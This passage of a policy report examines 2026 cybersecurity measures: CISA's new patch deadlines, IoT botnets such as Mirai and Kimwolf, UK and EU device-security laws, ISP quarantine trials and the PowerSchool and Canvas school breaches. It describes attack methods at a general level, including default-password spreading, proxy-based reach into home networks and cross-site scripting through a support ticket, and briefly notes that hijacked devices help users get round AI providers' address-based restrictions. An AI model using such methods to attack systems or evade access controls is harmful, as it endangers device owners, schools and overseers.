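On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Directive 26-04, which replaced its 2019 and 2021 directives (Toulas 2026, *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*). In its announcement, CISA (2026) said that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. The agency also said that the directive reflected priorities in an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before (CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability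 patching in a new way*).

The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers automate the whole attack, from finding the target to breaking in?
- Does the flaw give them total control of the software, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. "Check" in the table means the agency must also examine the machine for signs that somebody has already broken in.

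| | Partial control, cannot automate | Total control, cannot automate | Partial control, can automate | Total control, can automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the catalog, reachable | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |
| In the catalog, not reachable | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Not in the catalog, reachable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in the catalog, not reachable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

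In the earlier example, patching on day 3 instead of day 14 would cut the agency's exposure from 13 days to 2. The check matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

Agencies can also get more time to patch a machine by taking it off the internet, which moves it down a row in the table. The directive allows this extra time even where the flaw remains. The same measure would have stopped the FortiGate attacker completely.

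The directive no longer always requires evidence of an attack. An agency has three days to patch a flaw outside the catalog if outsiders can reach it, automate the attack and gain total control. This partly answers an objection in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, that CISA's guidance ignores flaws that attackers use before CISA has listed them. The firm's stronger objection is that the guidance does not deal with flaws that have no patch. It also calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic".

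CISA replies that agencies will have less work to do on other vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. He and CISA may disagree less than it seems, because 1% of a very large number of vulnerabilities can still mean many three-day deadlines.

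When an agency is in a hurry, testing is the step it is most likely to skip. In May, when CISA was reportedly considering the change, security experts raised this objection in a CSO Online article that longform.social reposted. One said that no responsible IT team would release patches without proper testing. A bad patch can take down a service just as an attacker can, and for most flaws the bad patch may usually be the greater risk. The directive's short deadlines make more sense for the few flaws where an attack is likely and would be serious.

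### Early results

It is too early to say whether agencies can meet the new patching timelines, which become compulsory only on 7 December 2026. Agencies had until 7 August to bring their policies into line. Two events in October give a hint of how well they might do.

Late that month, CISA gave agencies until Thursday, 29 October, to fix critical PHP flaws that attackers were already using, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). Agencies therefore faced deadlines of a few days even before the new timelines took effect. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that the flaws could let hackers take over government web servers without a password, but it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded. Without that number, it would be impossible to tell how much harm the deadline had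 prevented, even if every agency met it.

The other event was a failure, a breach that exposed personal details of thousands of FBI employees, as Winter and Satter (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*. The FBI's cyber chief blamed a contractor who had not applied an available fix, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*. It is unclear whether any CISA deadline applied to that system. But the case shows that an agency bound by a mandate may not employ the person who installs the patch, a gap the mandate has to close.

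CISA has limited power over that gap. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the directive binds contractors only where their contracts say so, though it tells agencies to review those contracts. Cloud companies face stronger pressure from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. It had planned to make its own new patching rules compulsory in June 2027, but because of the directive it moved the date to 7 December 2026. It will revoke the certification of any service that still does not comply after 7 March 2027, so a supplier that patches too slowly could lose its federal customers.

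### Organisations without security staff

AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local governments to adopt the same rules. Some of the directive would suit the school district well, because CISA publishes free answers to three of the four questions for every numbered flaw. The two IT staff would only have to work out whether outsiders can reach the machine. That might let them safely leave much of the patching until the summer holidays.

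Inside Privacy summarises the emergency procedure CISA recommends for the most urgent cases. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalog, a federal agency identifies its affected systems and calls in a response team. Within a day it saves evidence from the machines' memory and installs the patch. It spends the second day looking for signs of an intruder and completes a written report by the end of the third. The district has nobody who can do this, and if CISA lists the flaw on a Friday evening, its staff may not be back at work until much of the three days has passed.

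The federal mandate may have raised on-time repairs by 15 percentage points, but it applied to organisations that had staff to carry it out. At a school district, the most likely obstacle is that nobody knows a vulnerable machine exists or how to patch it, and a fine would come out of the budget that pays the IT staff. A mandate for such organisations would need to come with money or outside help.

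Putting the obligation on suppliers could work better. When a cloud company patches a service it runs, every customer gets the fix the same day, including those who have never heard of the catalog. FedRAMP's rules could therefore help some schools and town governments that buy the same services as federal agencies. The benefit is smaller where a company runs a separate version for the government and patches the version for other customers more slowly.

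Automatic updates do much the same for software on the customer's own machines. The developer tests the patch and the machine installs it, so nobody at the school district has to notice the announcement or find time to act on it. Abbasi argues that repairs that depend on human approval are already about as fast as they can get, and that only automation can speed them up further. Qualys sells automated patching and so has an interest in this claim, but four years of data support it, showing that organisations did more and more work and still fell behind. The case for automation is even stronger for small organisations that have no approval process to lose.

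Automatic updates can also spread a mistake to every user at once. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Developers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small share of machines first. A hospital may still want to choose when a scanner or a patient monitor restarts. For an ordinary office computer or a school's web server, an occasional bad update is probably less dangerous than a flaw that goes unpatched for half a year.

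Automatic updates also work only while the manufacturer still writes patches for the product. The owner of an old home router may never learn that it has a flaw, and if the manufacturer has ended support, there is no patch to install.

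## Security laws for consumer devices

Federal agencies have staff who read CISA's directives, but the owner of a home camera or router may never look at its settings after plugging it in. Owners also have little reason to look, because criminals who hijack these devices mostly use them to attack somebody else. Several governments have therefore put security duties on the companies that make and sell the devices. The UK did so in April 2024, and its experience shows what such a law can fix and how hard it is to tell whether the law works.

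### From Mirai to Kimwolf

A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices that one attacker controls. Attackers often use botnets for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of devices send traffic to one website or server until real visitors can't get through.

The Mirai botnet of 2016 spread through factory passwords. Makers had shipped cameras, video recorders and routers with the same login on every unit, and on some models the owner could not change the password. An infected device tried random internet addresses, looking for an old remote-control service called Telnet. Where it found one, it tried logins from a list of about 60 factory defaults. If a login worked, a server installed Mirai on the new device, which then started searching as well.

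*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that the Mirai malware had infected about 65,000 devices after 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. In September 2016, Mirai forced the website of security journalist Brian Krebs offline with roughly 620 gigabits of traffic per second. A month later, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. Between the two attacks, one of Mirai's creators published its code, and other criminals have built on it ever since.

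In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities took action against four newer botnets and the people who ran them. The botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly things like video recorders, webcams and wifi routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the traffic that hit Krebs's site. The operators also sold access to other criminals, and some victims received demands for money.

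| Botnet | Attack commands alleged | How it spread or what set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Aisuru | More than 200,000 | The oldest of the four, from late 2024 |
| JackSkid | More than 90,000 | Also reached devices behind home routers |
| Kimwolf | More than 25,000 | Grew out of Aisuru, reached devices behind home routers |
| Mossad | More than 1,000 | Much the smallest by this count |

These figures come from prosecutors, and the number of commands doesn't measure the number of victims, since an attacker can send many commands against one website. The number of devices is also uncertain. Akamai, an internet company that helped with the takedown, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf had used between 1 and 4 million devices.

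Kimwolf is the most difficult of the four for lawmakers because it did not depend on factory passwords. Home routers normally block connections from outside, but Kimwolf's operators got around this through residential proxy networks, CyberScoop reported. These services route customers' traffic through ordinary people's home connections, sometimes without the household's knowledge. The operators sent commands through the proxies to other devices in the same home, many of them cheap Android TV boxes that accepted remote commands without a password. The news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Kimwolf's spread slowed somewhat after the security company Synthient published the method in January, but that several other botnets then copied it.

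The criminals behind BADBOX 2.0 infected cheap Android devices with malware, either in the supply chain or through apps that buyers installed during set-up. The security company HUMAN reported more than a million infected devices in March 2025. In July, Google, which sued the alleged operators, put the number above ten million. The criminals used the devices mainly for advertising fraud and for selling proxy connections.

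A takedown removes the servers that control a botnet but leaves most of the devices as easy to hijack as before. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Kimwolf's imitators were competing for the same pool of vulnerable devices, so taking down one botnet may free devices for another. Arrests can have more effect. In May, Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, KrebsOnSecurity reported. By September, attacks had become fewer but more intense, according to *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026). Police action had had some effect, but the remaining attackers were using larger botnets and hijacked cloud servers. The move to cloud servers may be displacement, though attackers might have wanted the extra power anyway.

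### Who pays for an insecure camera

Suppose 300,000 hijacked cameras take part in an attack that costs the victim $30,000, which is within the range of losses some victims reported to US authorities. Each camera's share of the damage is ten cents. The owners do not know about the damage, and no victim would find it worth suing 300,000 households for ten cents each.

The owner may not notice a slower connection. If all three million devices in the four botnets had joined in one attack, each would have needed to send only 10 megabits per second to reach 30 terabits per second. Fewer devices probably took part and sent more each, but a household that isn't uploading anything could easily miss the slowdown.

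An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who could prevent it. Here it weakens the usual pressure on both makers and owners to keep devices secure. A buyer comparing two cameras can see the price and the picture quality but not the security, and wouldn't gain much from the more secure one, so a maker that spends money on updates for old models has trouble earning it back. *Cyber Security of Consumer IoT*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), reports a survey of only 33 makers, done before the UK law took effect. Three of them (9%) were very concerned about cyberattacks, and another 39% were quite concerned.

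The harm equation fits botnets slightly awkwardly because the weak target and the victim are different. The owner of a website under attack cannot patch other people's cameras and can only pay a specialist company to absorb the traffic. Hardening the cameras would reduce that traffic, and even partial success would help, since a botnet with half as many devices can send roughly half as much.

### The UK's three duties

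The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, together with regulations from 2023, has applied since 29 April 2024. The government's guidance, *Regulations*, gives three security requirements:

- No universal default or easily guessable passwords.
- Published information on how to report a security problem.
- A published minimum period during which the product will get security updates.

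The password rule is aimed at Mirai, which broke into devices using a list of default passwords. That list would not have worked on a camera that had its own random password or made the owner choose one. The rule less clearly helps with a TV box that accepts commands without a password, and it does nothing about preinstalled malware.

The other two duties work less directly. A contact address lets researchers report flaws, but the maker still has to write a patch and get it onto the device. Publishing the support period lets buyers compare products, though it's unclear how many check it before buying. The law sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by announcing a very short one, and buyers can then keep using the product for years after the updates stop.

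Importers and retailers also have duties, which matters because most of the makers are abroad. DSIT's researchers looked at 394 companies that make connected products sold in the UK and found that 67 were based in the UK, 134 in the US and 83 in China. A UK regulator may struggle to fine a small factory overseas, but it can stop a British shop from selling the factory's cameras.

The law leaves out medical devices, smart meters, electric car chargers, most computers and, since 2025, many vehicles. Some of these have their own security rules. For products the law does cover, the company declares its own compliance. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* confirms that no outside body has to test the product. This keeps costs low, but a false or careless declaration may go unnoticed until somebody buys the product and checks it.

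The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *New product security regime for smart devices*, an advice page for businesses in Northern Ireland. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), lists its other powers in *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). It can order a company to comply by a certain date, stop it from selling a product or make it recall units already sold. If the company ignores a recall order, OPSS can carry out the recall itself and charge the company. It can also add a daily penalty while a breach continues.

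### What the compliance checks found

These powers are strong on paper, and many companies seem to have needed pressure to comply. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reports that the testing company SafeShark checked 124 products within days of the deadline and found that 92 of them (74%) did not meet the requirements. SafeShark sells compliance testing, so a high failure rate is good for its business, but the regulator's own results were similar. In the first year, OPSS (2025) assessed 82 home, lifestyle and children's devices and found some degree of non-compliance in 75% of those that the law covered.

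The two samples contained different products and neither was random, so the figures of 74% and 75% don't establish that nothing improved in between. OPSS chooses what to check partly by risk, so its figure is probably worse than the rate for all products in shops.

Non-compliance also covers both minor and serious failures. A camera with a unique password but no published support period breaks the law, but Mirai could not have guessed its password. SafeShark found the required information on reporting flaws on only 41% of makers' websites, so missing information explains many of the failures. An overall failure rate therefore doesn't show what share of new products still have a shared password, which is the figure that matters most for botnets.

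Makers had expected more trouble with information than with engineering. In *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, the full report on DSIT's survey, they described the requirements as generally straightforward, except for the support period. The most widely met requirement was the reporting contact, but only 19 of 33 companies already met it for all their products. DSIT says that far fewer companies took part than it had hoped. Those that did were probably more interested in security than those that never replied, so the real proportion may have been lower.

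OPSS has mostly responded with advice, telling businesses about the failures it found and reminding them of their duties. In its second year, it assessed more than 100 products, checked more than 200 makers' policies for handling reported flaws, and said it was "building evidence for future enforcement".

OPSS seems to have taken no formal action under the law so far. It publishes the notices it serves, and its list for the law's first months consists largely of recalls of life jackets and climbing harnesses. The lists from April 2025 to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 contain plywood, safety glass, toys and a children's foaming soap, but no camera or router with a bad password. Judging by its headings, the list for the winter of 2024 to 2025 has no category for device security either. OPSS may add older cases later, and a warning letter can persuade a company without appearing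 on any list. Still, a maker deciding in 2026 whether to comply could reasonably think a fine unlikely.

Regulators normally enforce a law gently in its first years, and fining hundreds of companies over missing web pages would look unreasonable. The case for patience is weaker for shared passwords, because the UK government advised companies to drop them in 2018, in a voluntary code. A few well-publicised orders to stop selling products with shared passwords would cost OPSS little and might influence importers more than another year of advice.

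### The missing evidence on infections

All of this evidence concerns compliance, and there appears to be no published study showing that the UK law has reduced the number of infected devices.

The official reviews don't fill the gap. The RPC, an independent committee, rated the government's impact assessment fit for purpose in *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023), but it was judging a forecast, a year before the law applied. The government was still collecting businesses' views for its interim review of the law in August 2026, when the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, invited its members to a meeting with officials. The questions covered costs, difficulties in implementing the law and its effects on businesses and consumers. Companies can answer well about costs and implementation, but they are unlikely to know how many of their old cameras are part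 of a botnet.

Researchers can measure infections because a device infected with Mirai, while searching for others, eventually contacts an address they monitor. They can often identify the device's country and sometimes its maker. They could compare the infection rates of the same company's models from before and after April 2024, or follow the UK and a similar country without such a law over several years. A simple before-and-after count for the UK would be misleading, because one arrest or newly discovered flaw can affect the total far more than a gradual change in the products on sale.

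### Rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further than the UK law. Under the text adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to design products securely, fix flaws and supply security updates for the product's expected life, normally at least five years. Updates should install automatically by default where that makes sense. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2025, older EU rules on radio equipment have also required basic security in most wireless devices that connect to the internet.

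The difference in support periods could matter more than the passwords. Suppose a device model sells steadily and people use each unit for six years. If the maker supports each unit for two years, two-thirds of the units in use no longer get updates. With five years of support, the share falls to one-sixth. Both figures assume the maker keeps its promise and the devices install the updates.

California acted before either, and has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since January 2020. A device that people can log in to from outside the home meets this requirement if it has a unique password or makes the owner set a new one. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so an owner or a DDoS victim cannot sue under it.

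The US federal government chose a voluntary label. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024 for products that pass security tests, but UL Solutions, the testing company running the programme, withdrew in December 2025. Federal purchasing rules may still lead some companies to adopt the label. Mondaq's *Understanding Compliance FCC’s Final Rule on IoT Cybersecurity Labeling* describes an executive order that would require companies selling consumer devices to the federal government to carry it from 4 January 2027. This gives little incentive to a company that makes cheap TV boxes and has no federal customers. A label also relies on buyers caring about harm that mostly falls on others.

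In 2026 the FCC also banned new foreign-made consumer routers outright. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* explains that the ban covers even American companies if they manufacture abroad. The ban is based partly on a finding that foreign-made routers are a severe cybersecurity risk. But a factory's location is a poor guide to whether its routers share a password or how long they get updates. If the ban makes new routers scarcer or more expensive, people may also keep their old ones for longer, which would weaken security.

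### Devices already in homes

Laws on new products share one large limitation, which is that people keep using the old ones. Assume that every device lasts six years and that people replace them at a steady rate. This lifetime is an assumption for the sake of the calculation. A smart speaker may last less and a router or doorbell more. If the lifetime is $L$ and the law has applied for $t$ years, the share of devices in use that someone bought under the law is

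$$\text{share covered} = \frac{t}{L} \quad \text{for } t \le L$$

By early December 2026 the UK law had applied for about 2.6 years, so the share was 2.6 / 6, or 43%.

| Assumed lifetime | Share covered by December 2026 | All devices covered by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 65% | April 2028 |
| 6 years | 43% | April 2030 |
| 10 years | 26% | April 2034 |

Real devices vary in how long they last. If they break or are thrown away at random, with an average life of six years, the share of recent devices is $1 - e^{-2.6/6}$, about 35%, and a few very old devices stay in use for decades. But people own more connected devices every year, which raises that share.

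Devices covered by the law may also fail to comply with it. If only a quarter of new products met every requirement, as the OPSS checks might suggest, about 11% of all devices in use would be fully compliant. That figure is probably too low, because the checks counted models rather than units sold, and the big brands that sell most of the units may comply more often.

UK households own an average of nine connected devices, according to Cyber Exchange's *PSTI product security regime comes into force*. Across about 28 million households, that makes roughly 250 million devices, although some, such as laptops, fall outside the law. On the six-year assumption, around 140 million date from before April 2024. Many of these are secure, but OPSS has no easy way to reach the ones that aren't.

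American bans have the same gap. In 2026 the FCC prohibited the import and marketing of equipment the government had listed as a security risk by 2024, but said people could keep using what they had already bought. The EU's reporting duty is a partial exception, since it also applies to products sold before the main duties begin. If a maker has to report that attackers are exploiting an old router, the authorities can at least warn people.

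California offers a rough check on how much time alone will achieve. Its law is almost seven years old, so under the six-year assumption, nearly every device in the state should be newer than the law. Makers rarely produce a separate version for one state, so much of the US market should have benefited too. Yet in March 2026, hundreds of thousands of the devices in the four botnets were in the US. Slow replacement does not explain this well. Weak enforcement might, and so might newer botnets' lower reliance on passwords.

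National laws are also limited because botnets are international. Even if the UK secured every device in the country, most of the three million hijacked devices could still attack British websites. Each country's effort would also protect websites abroad, so each has less incentive to act than the total harm would justify. The UK law does more good if manufacturers change their products for all customers, as they probably would when adding unique passwords.

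### Quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider can reach an old camera without waiting for the owner to replace it, because the provider can see which connection the attack traffic comes from and knows the customer's address. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when a provider acts on this information.

Researchers worked with a medium-sized internet provider and 220 of its customers who had a Mirai infection, first in an observational study and then in a randomised trial. In the trial, some customers were quarantined, which meant they lost most internet access until they dealt with the infection, and their browser showed a page explaining it. Others got only an email, and a control group got no message. The researchers then checked for signs that the infected devices were still scanning for others to infect.

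In quarantine, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days. The emails had no visible effect compared with sending nothing. Surprisingly, between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared among customers who received no notification, both in the control group and in two other networks.

Without a quarantine, 26% to 42% of infections remained, compared with 8% with it. The fairer measure of the quarantine's effect is therefore the difference of 18 to 34 percentage points. By that measure, it still removed roughly 70% to 80% of the infections that would otherwise have persisted.

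Much of the spontaneous recovery probably occurred because Mirai sits in a device's temporary memory, so switching the device off and on again removes it. Only 5% of the customers who had got rid of Mirai caught another infection in the following five months. More reinfections would be expected if the passwords stayed the same, since Mirai reinfected real devices within minutes in the laboratory. The researchers considered several explanations for the low rate and found none satisfactory.

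The customers often succeeded without understanding the problem. Some tried to clean an infected camera by running antivirus software on their computer. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez et al., 2021) describes a later trial with 177 customers. Only 24% of those notified carried out all five recommended steps, although 92% did at least one. Following the advice made cleanup more likely to succeed, while the presence of rival malware made it less likely.

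These results may not carry over to the botnets of 2026. Where the malware is part of the device's built-in software, as on many BADBOX devices, restarting does not help, and the only reliable fix may be to throw the device away. A household that gets a warning from its provider is more likely to restart a camera than to throw away a working television box. Criminals have also sent many fake warnings, so a customer who ignores such a message is not necessarily careless.

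Quarantines also cost the provider money, because quarantined customers phone the helpdesk, and some get angry and may leave. Most of the benefit goes to strangers on other networks, so the provider has the same weak incentive as the maker and the owner. For this reason, Çetin and colleagues doubted that quarantines would spread on their own. A government could require them or pay for them, and the cost per infected household would probably be modest compared with replacing millions of devices early. Any such rule would need an exception for people who rely on their connection for a medical alarm or emergency calls.

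The authorities can sometimes disable malware on devices without involving the owners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes how the FBI in 2024 took over the servers behind a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, which hackers working for the Chinese state had used. The FBI then sent commands that disabled the malware, despite the hackers' attempts to stop it. This method is fast, but it requires a court's permission and control of the attackers' servers, and it does not fix the flaw that let the attackers in.

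### How much the botnets depend on AI

Three Americans aged about 20 built Mirai in 2016, years before a language model could have helped them. KrebsOnSecurity's sources named a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old in Germany as the main suspects behind Kimwolf. People with few resources could evidently build very large botnets before AI made it easier, though being young doesn't mean they lacked skill.

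Neither the Justice Department nor KrebsOnSecurity mentions AI in describing the four botnets. This is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because counting infected devices doesn't show how the code was written, and by 2025 plenty of programmers used AI for everyday work. However, the known methods, such as trying 60 passwords, could be carried out with ordinary tools. Kimwolf's route through the proxy networks took some ingenuity, but others could copy it once Synthient had published it.

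Restricting AI would therefore probably have done little so far to reduce the harm from these botnets. If AI had increased that harm by a hypothetical 10%, a perfect restriction would have removed about 9% of the total, and less if attackers had found substitutes. Nobody has measured the real increase.

AI could matter more from now on. Cheap devices run software that few experts have examined, and a model that is good at finding flaws could check hundreds of products in the time a person needs for one. An attacker could also use the model to adapt existing malware to many kinds of device. Restricting who can use AI might delay a new wave of botnets, but the delay would help less than it would for a web browser or a cloud service, because nobody will use the time to patch a TV box whose maker has stopped supporting it.

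Hardening these devices could even make restrictions on AI easier to enforce. An AI company that excludes users in certain countries, or tries to keep out people it has banned, relies partly on their internet addresses. Hijacked home devices are useful for getting round such checks, because a connection through one looks like an ordinary household's. Fewer hijacked routers and TV boxes would make these disguises scarcer and more expensive.

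## Data breaches at schools and their suppliers

When criminals steal a school's records, they harm its own pupils and staff, whereas a hijacked camera mostly harms strangers. The school may have had little power to prevent the theft, because the records are often on a supplier's servers. Two supplier breaches, PowerSchool in 2024 and Canvas in 2026, together affected thousands of schools.

### Why schools are easy to attack

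Schools hold birth dates, medical notes and sometimes government identity numbers. *Why AI Is a Big Problem for School Cybersecurity* (Prothero, 2026) reports that criminals pay more for a child's social security number than for an adult's, because children have no credit history and nobody alerts the parents when a thief uses the number. School budgets and staff email addresses are often public, which helps attackers impersonate a superintendent or contractor. A district whose systems are down also faces heavy public pressure to give in to the attackers' demands.

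*Is AI Ready to Protect Schools From Cyberattacks?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that districts use far more technology than they used to, but the money and staff to look after it have not kept up. Doug Levin, who runs a nonprofit that helps schools prevent attacks, told Langreo that many districts lack the resources for basic defences. Old software adds to the problem. For example, Edwards found the 2012 PHP flaw unusually often at schools.

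The UK government's yearly *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* records whether a sample of institutions noticed a breach or attack in the past 12 months. In the 2025 edition, 60% of secondary schools and 44% of primary schools reported at least one, compared with 43% of businesses. Most had received phishing emails, which count even if they fooled nobody, so the figures reflect attempted attacks more than harm. The survey also misses attacks that schools didn't notice.

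### PowerSchool

PowerSchool sells a student information system, the database where a district keeps attendance, contact details and health information. Each district has its own copy. The company also ran PowerSource, a support portal connected to all its products. If a district set remote support to "always on", PowerSchool's technicians could access that district's database through the portal at any time.

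Ontario's privacy commissioner (IPC) reconstructed the theft in its *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025). The attacker used the login of a subcontractor who did technical support from outside the United States. PowerSchool's experts could not determine how the login was obtained. The account had wide access rights. The student databases had multi-factor authentication, but the portal did not, because it was old, many other systems depended on it and its designers had not planned for a second login step. The attacker ran a script that copied the student and educator tables from the districts' databases.

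The intruder was in the portal from 19 to 28 December 2024, according to PowerSchool's *Letter of Commitment to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2025). The company discovered the theft when a ransom demand arrived on 28 December. An unknown person had already used the same login in August and September. The Ontario commissioner found that PowerSchool missed this partly because it kept its access logs for too short a time.

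The PowerSchool theft affected about 5.2 million Canadians, 3.86 million of them in Ontario. The worldwide total is less certain. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, threats sent to the company mentioned more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers (*Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, 2025). But 60 million was also the number of students PowerSchool advertised on its website, and the attacker could only reach districts that had left remote support on. The true number may therefore be lower, although the tables also included former students.

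The attackers demanded about $2.85 million from PowerSchool, which paid a ransom and was shown a video of the data being deleted. In May 2025, school boards including those in Toronto and neighbouring Peel received new demands over the same data. PowerSchool said one member of the group had gone rogue. In October, a US court sentenced a 20-year-old Massachusetts college student to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $14.1 million in restitution. SecurityWeek reports that he had returned roughly $160,000 and that most of the ransom money was still missing, so his victims may not receive the full $14.1 million.

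A second login step on the portal would probably have stopped him, as it would have stopped the FortiGate attacker. After the breach, PowerSchool made its staff connect through a private network that requires this second step. Making this change in one place protected every customer.

The districts could have switched remote support on only when they needed it, which would have closed this route into their databases. They could also have deleted old records, which would have reduced the loss without making the break-in any harder. The Ontario commissioner found that some institutions had collected sensitive information they did not need and kept it far too long. PowerSchool offered those affected two years of identity protection or credit monitoring, but a thief can use a stolen identity number for much longer.

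The commissioner concluded that the 20 school boards and the education ministry had lacked reasonable safeguards, partly because they had not checked what PowerSchool was doing. It is doubtful how much they could have found out, since many boards received incomplete answers when they asked the company for information during the investigation. The Ontario and Alberta commissioners called on their governments to use public purchasing to strengthen schools' bargaining power, according to Alberta OIPC's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025). Even a province may be too small to bargain effectively. Newfoundland and Labrador's commissioner said in May 2026 that big technology companies can resist security demands from smaller governments, CJME reported.

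Restricting who can use AI would almost certainly have made no difference to the attack, which required the subcontractor's password. Neither the prosecutors' summary nor the Ontario account mentions AI, and anyone who can program could quickly write a script that copies two tables. The attacker may have asked a chatbot to write it, but in 2024 he had many to choose from.

### Canvas

Canvas is a website where teachers set assignments, post grades and exchange messages with students. More than 8,000 institutions use it, and it has over 30 million active users, according to MeriTalk. A criminal group called ShinyHunters got into Canvas through free accounts that its maker, the US company Instructure, also gave to individual teachers.

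The group used cross-site scripting, in which an attacker hides code in something that another person will open in a browser. The code then runs with that person's access rights. On EdTech's *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response* gives the sequence of events, based largely on a webinar that Instructure held for customers:

- On 22 April 2026 the attackers submitted a support ticket containing hidden code.
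- On 25 April a customer service employee opened the ticket, and the code ran in the employee's logged-in session.
- From 28 to 30 April the attackers used the employee's rights to copy data. Instructure noticed on the 29th and had shut them out by the 30th.
- On 6 May Instructure told customers that Canvas was fully operational and that there was no ongoing unauthorised activity.
- On 7 May the attackers used a second flaw of the same type to put a ransom note on the login pages of about 300 customers. Instructure took Canvas offline that afternoon.

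The stolen data included names, email addresses, course enrolments and messages. Instructure found no evidence that the attackers had taken passwords, birth dates or financial information, according to Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026). That makes the data less useful for identity theft than the data stolen from PowerSchool, although students' messages to teachers can contain sensitive information of almost any kind.

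The disruption was much worse than in the PowerSchool breach, when schools could keep working. The note appeared during final exams. School districts in a dozen states reported problems, as did universities including Harvard and Columbia, according to CNN's *Canvas hack* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026) describes a call in which one state's officials decided whether to cut off Canvas statewide. Many schools stayed disconnected because they no longer believed Instructure's assurances, and smaller institutions often had nobody who could judge whether reconnecting was safe.

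The institute puts the number of affected institutions at 8,809. The attackers had claimed that the breach affected nearly 9,000 schools and 275 million people, but Instructure had not verified those figures when Ticong (2026) reported them in *Canvas Breach May Put 275M Users, 9,000 Schools at Risk*. Instructure told Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, one of its customers, that the breach had not affected the university's data. According to Scroxton (2026), in *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*, the breach affected about 160 UK institutions, but the financial loss was too small for even the lowest category on the UK Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale.

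The institute describes a ransom demand of roughly $10 million. Krebs on Security reported that the gang had moved its deadline from 6 May to 12 May. On 11 May, Instructure announced an "agreement" in its *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026). It said that the gang had returned the data, supplied logs of its destruction and promised not to extort any customers. Instructure did not say whether it had paid, but The Record reported that it had. A similar promise did not protect PowerSchool's customers from extortion. A supplier that pays to protect its own customers also puts other suppliers at risk, because the payment gives the gang money and a reason to attack again.

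### What could have stopped the Canvas attackers

Federal Student Aid, the part of the US Department of Education that handles student loans and grants, told institutions that the breach showed the danger of accounts without multi-factor authentication. This is good general advice, but a second step at login would not have blocked this attack, because the employee had already logged in when the hidden code ran. Asking for that step again before sensitive actions might have blocked it, and Instructure has since added more checks of this kind. It also planned to bring back the free teacher accounts without support functions, which would remove the first route.

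The second intrusion looks more avoidable than the first. On EdTech criticized Instructure for apparently repairing the one flaw it knew about without searching the rest of Canvas for similar ones. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, also questioned why the company had failed to fix the underlying problems in the days between the attacks.

A school district, by contrast, could have done almost nothing to prevent either intrusion, because it could not see or repair the flaws. It also could not easily leave the platform. By August, schools were using Canvas again, and experts considered it unrealistic for districts to build their own platforms (Mangrum, 2026, *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack*).

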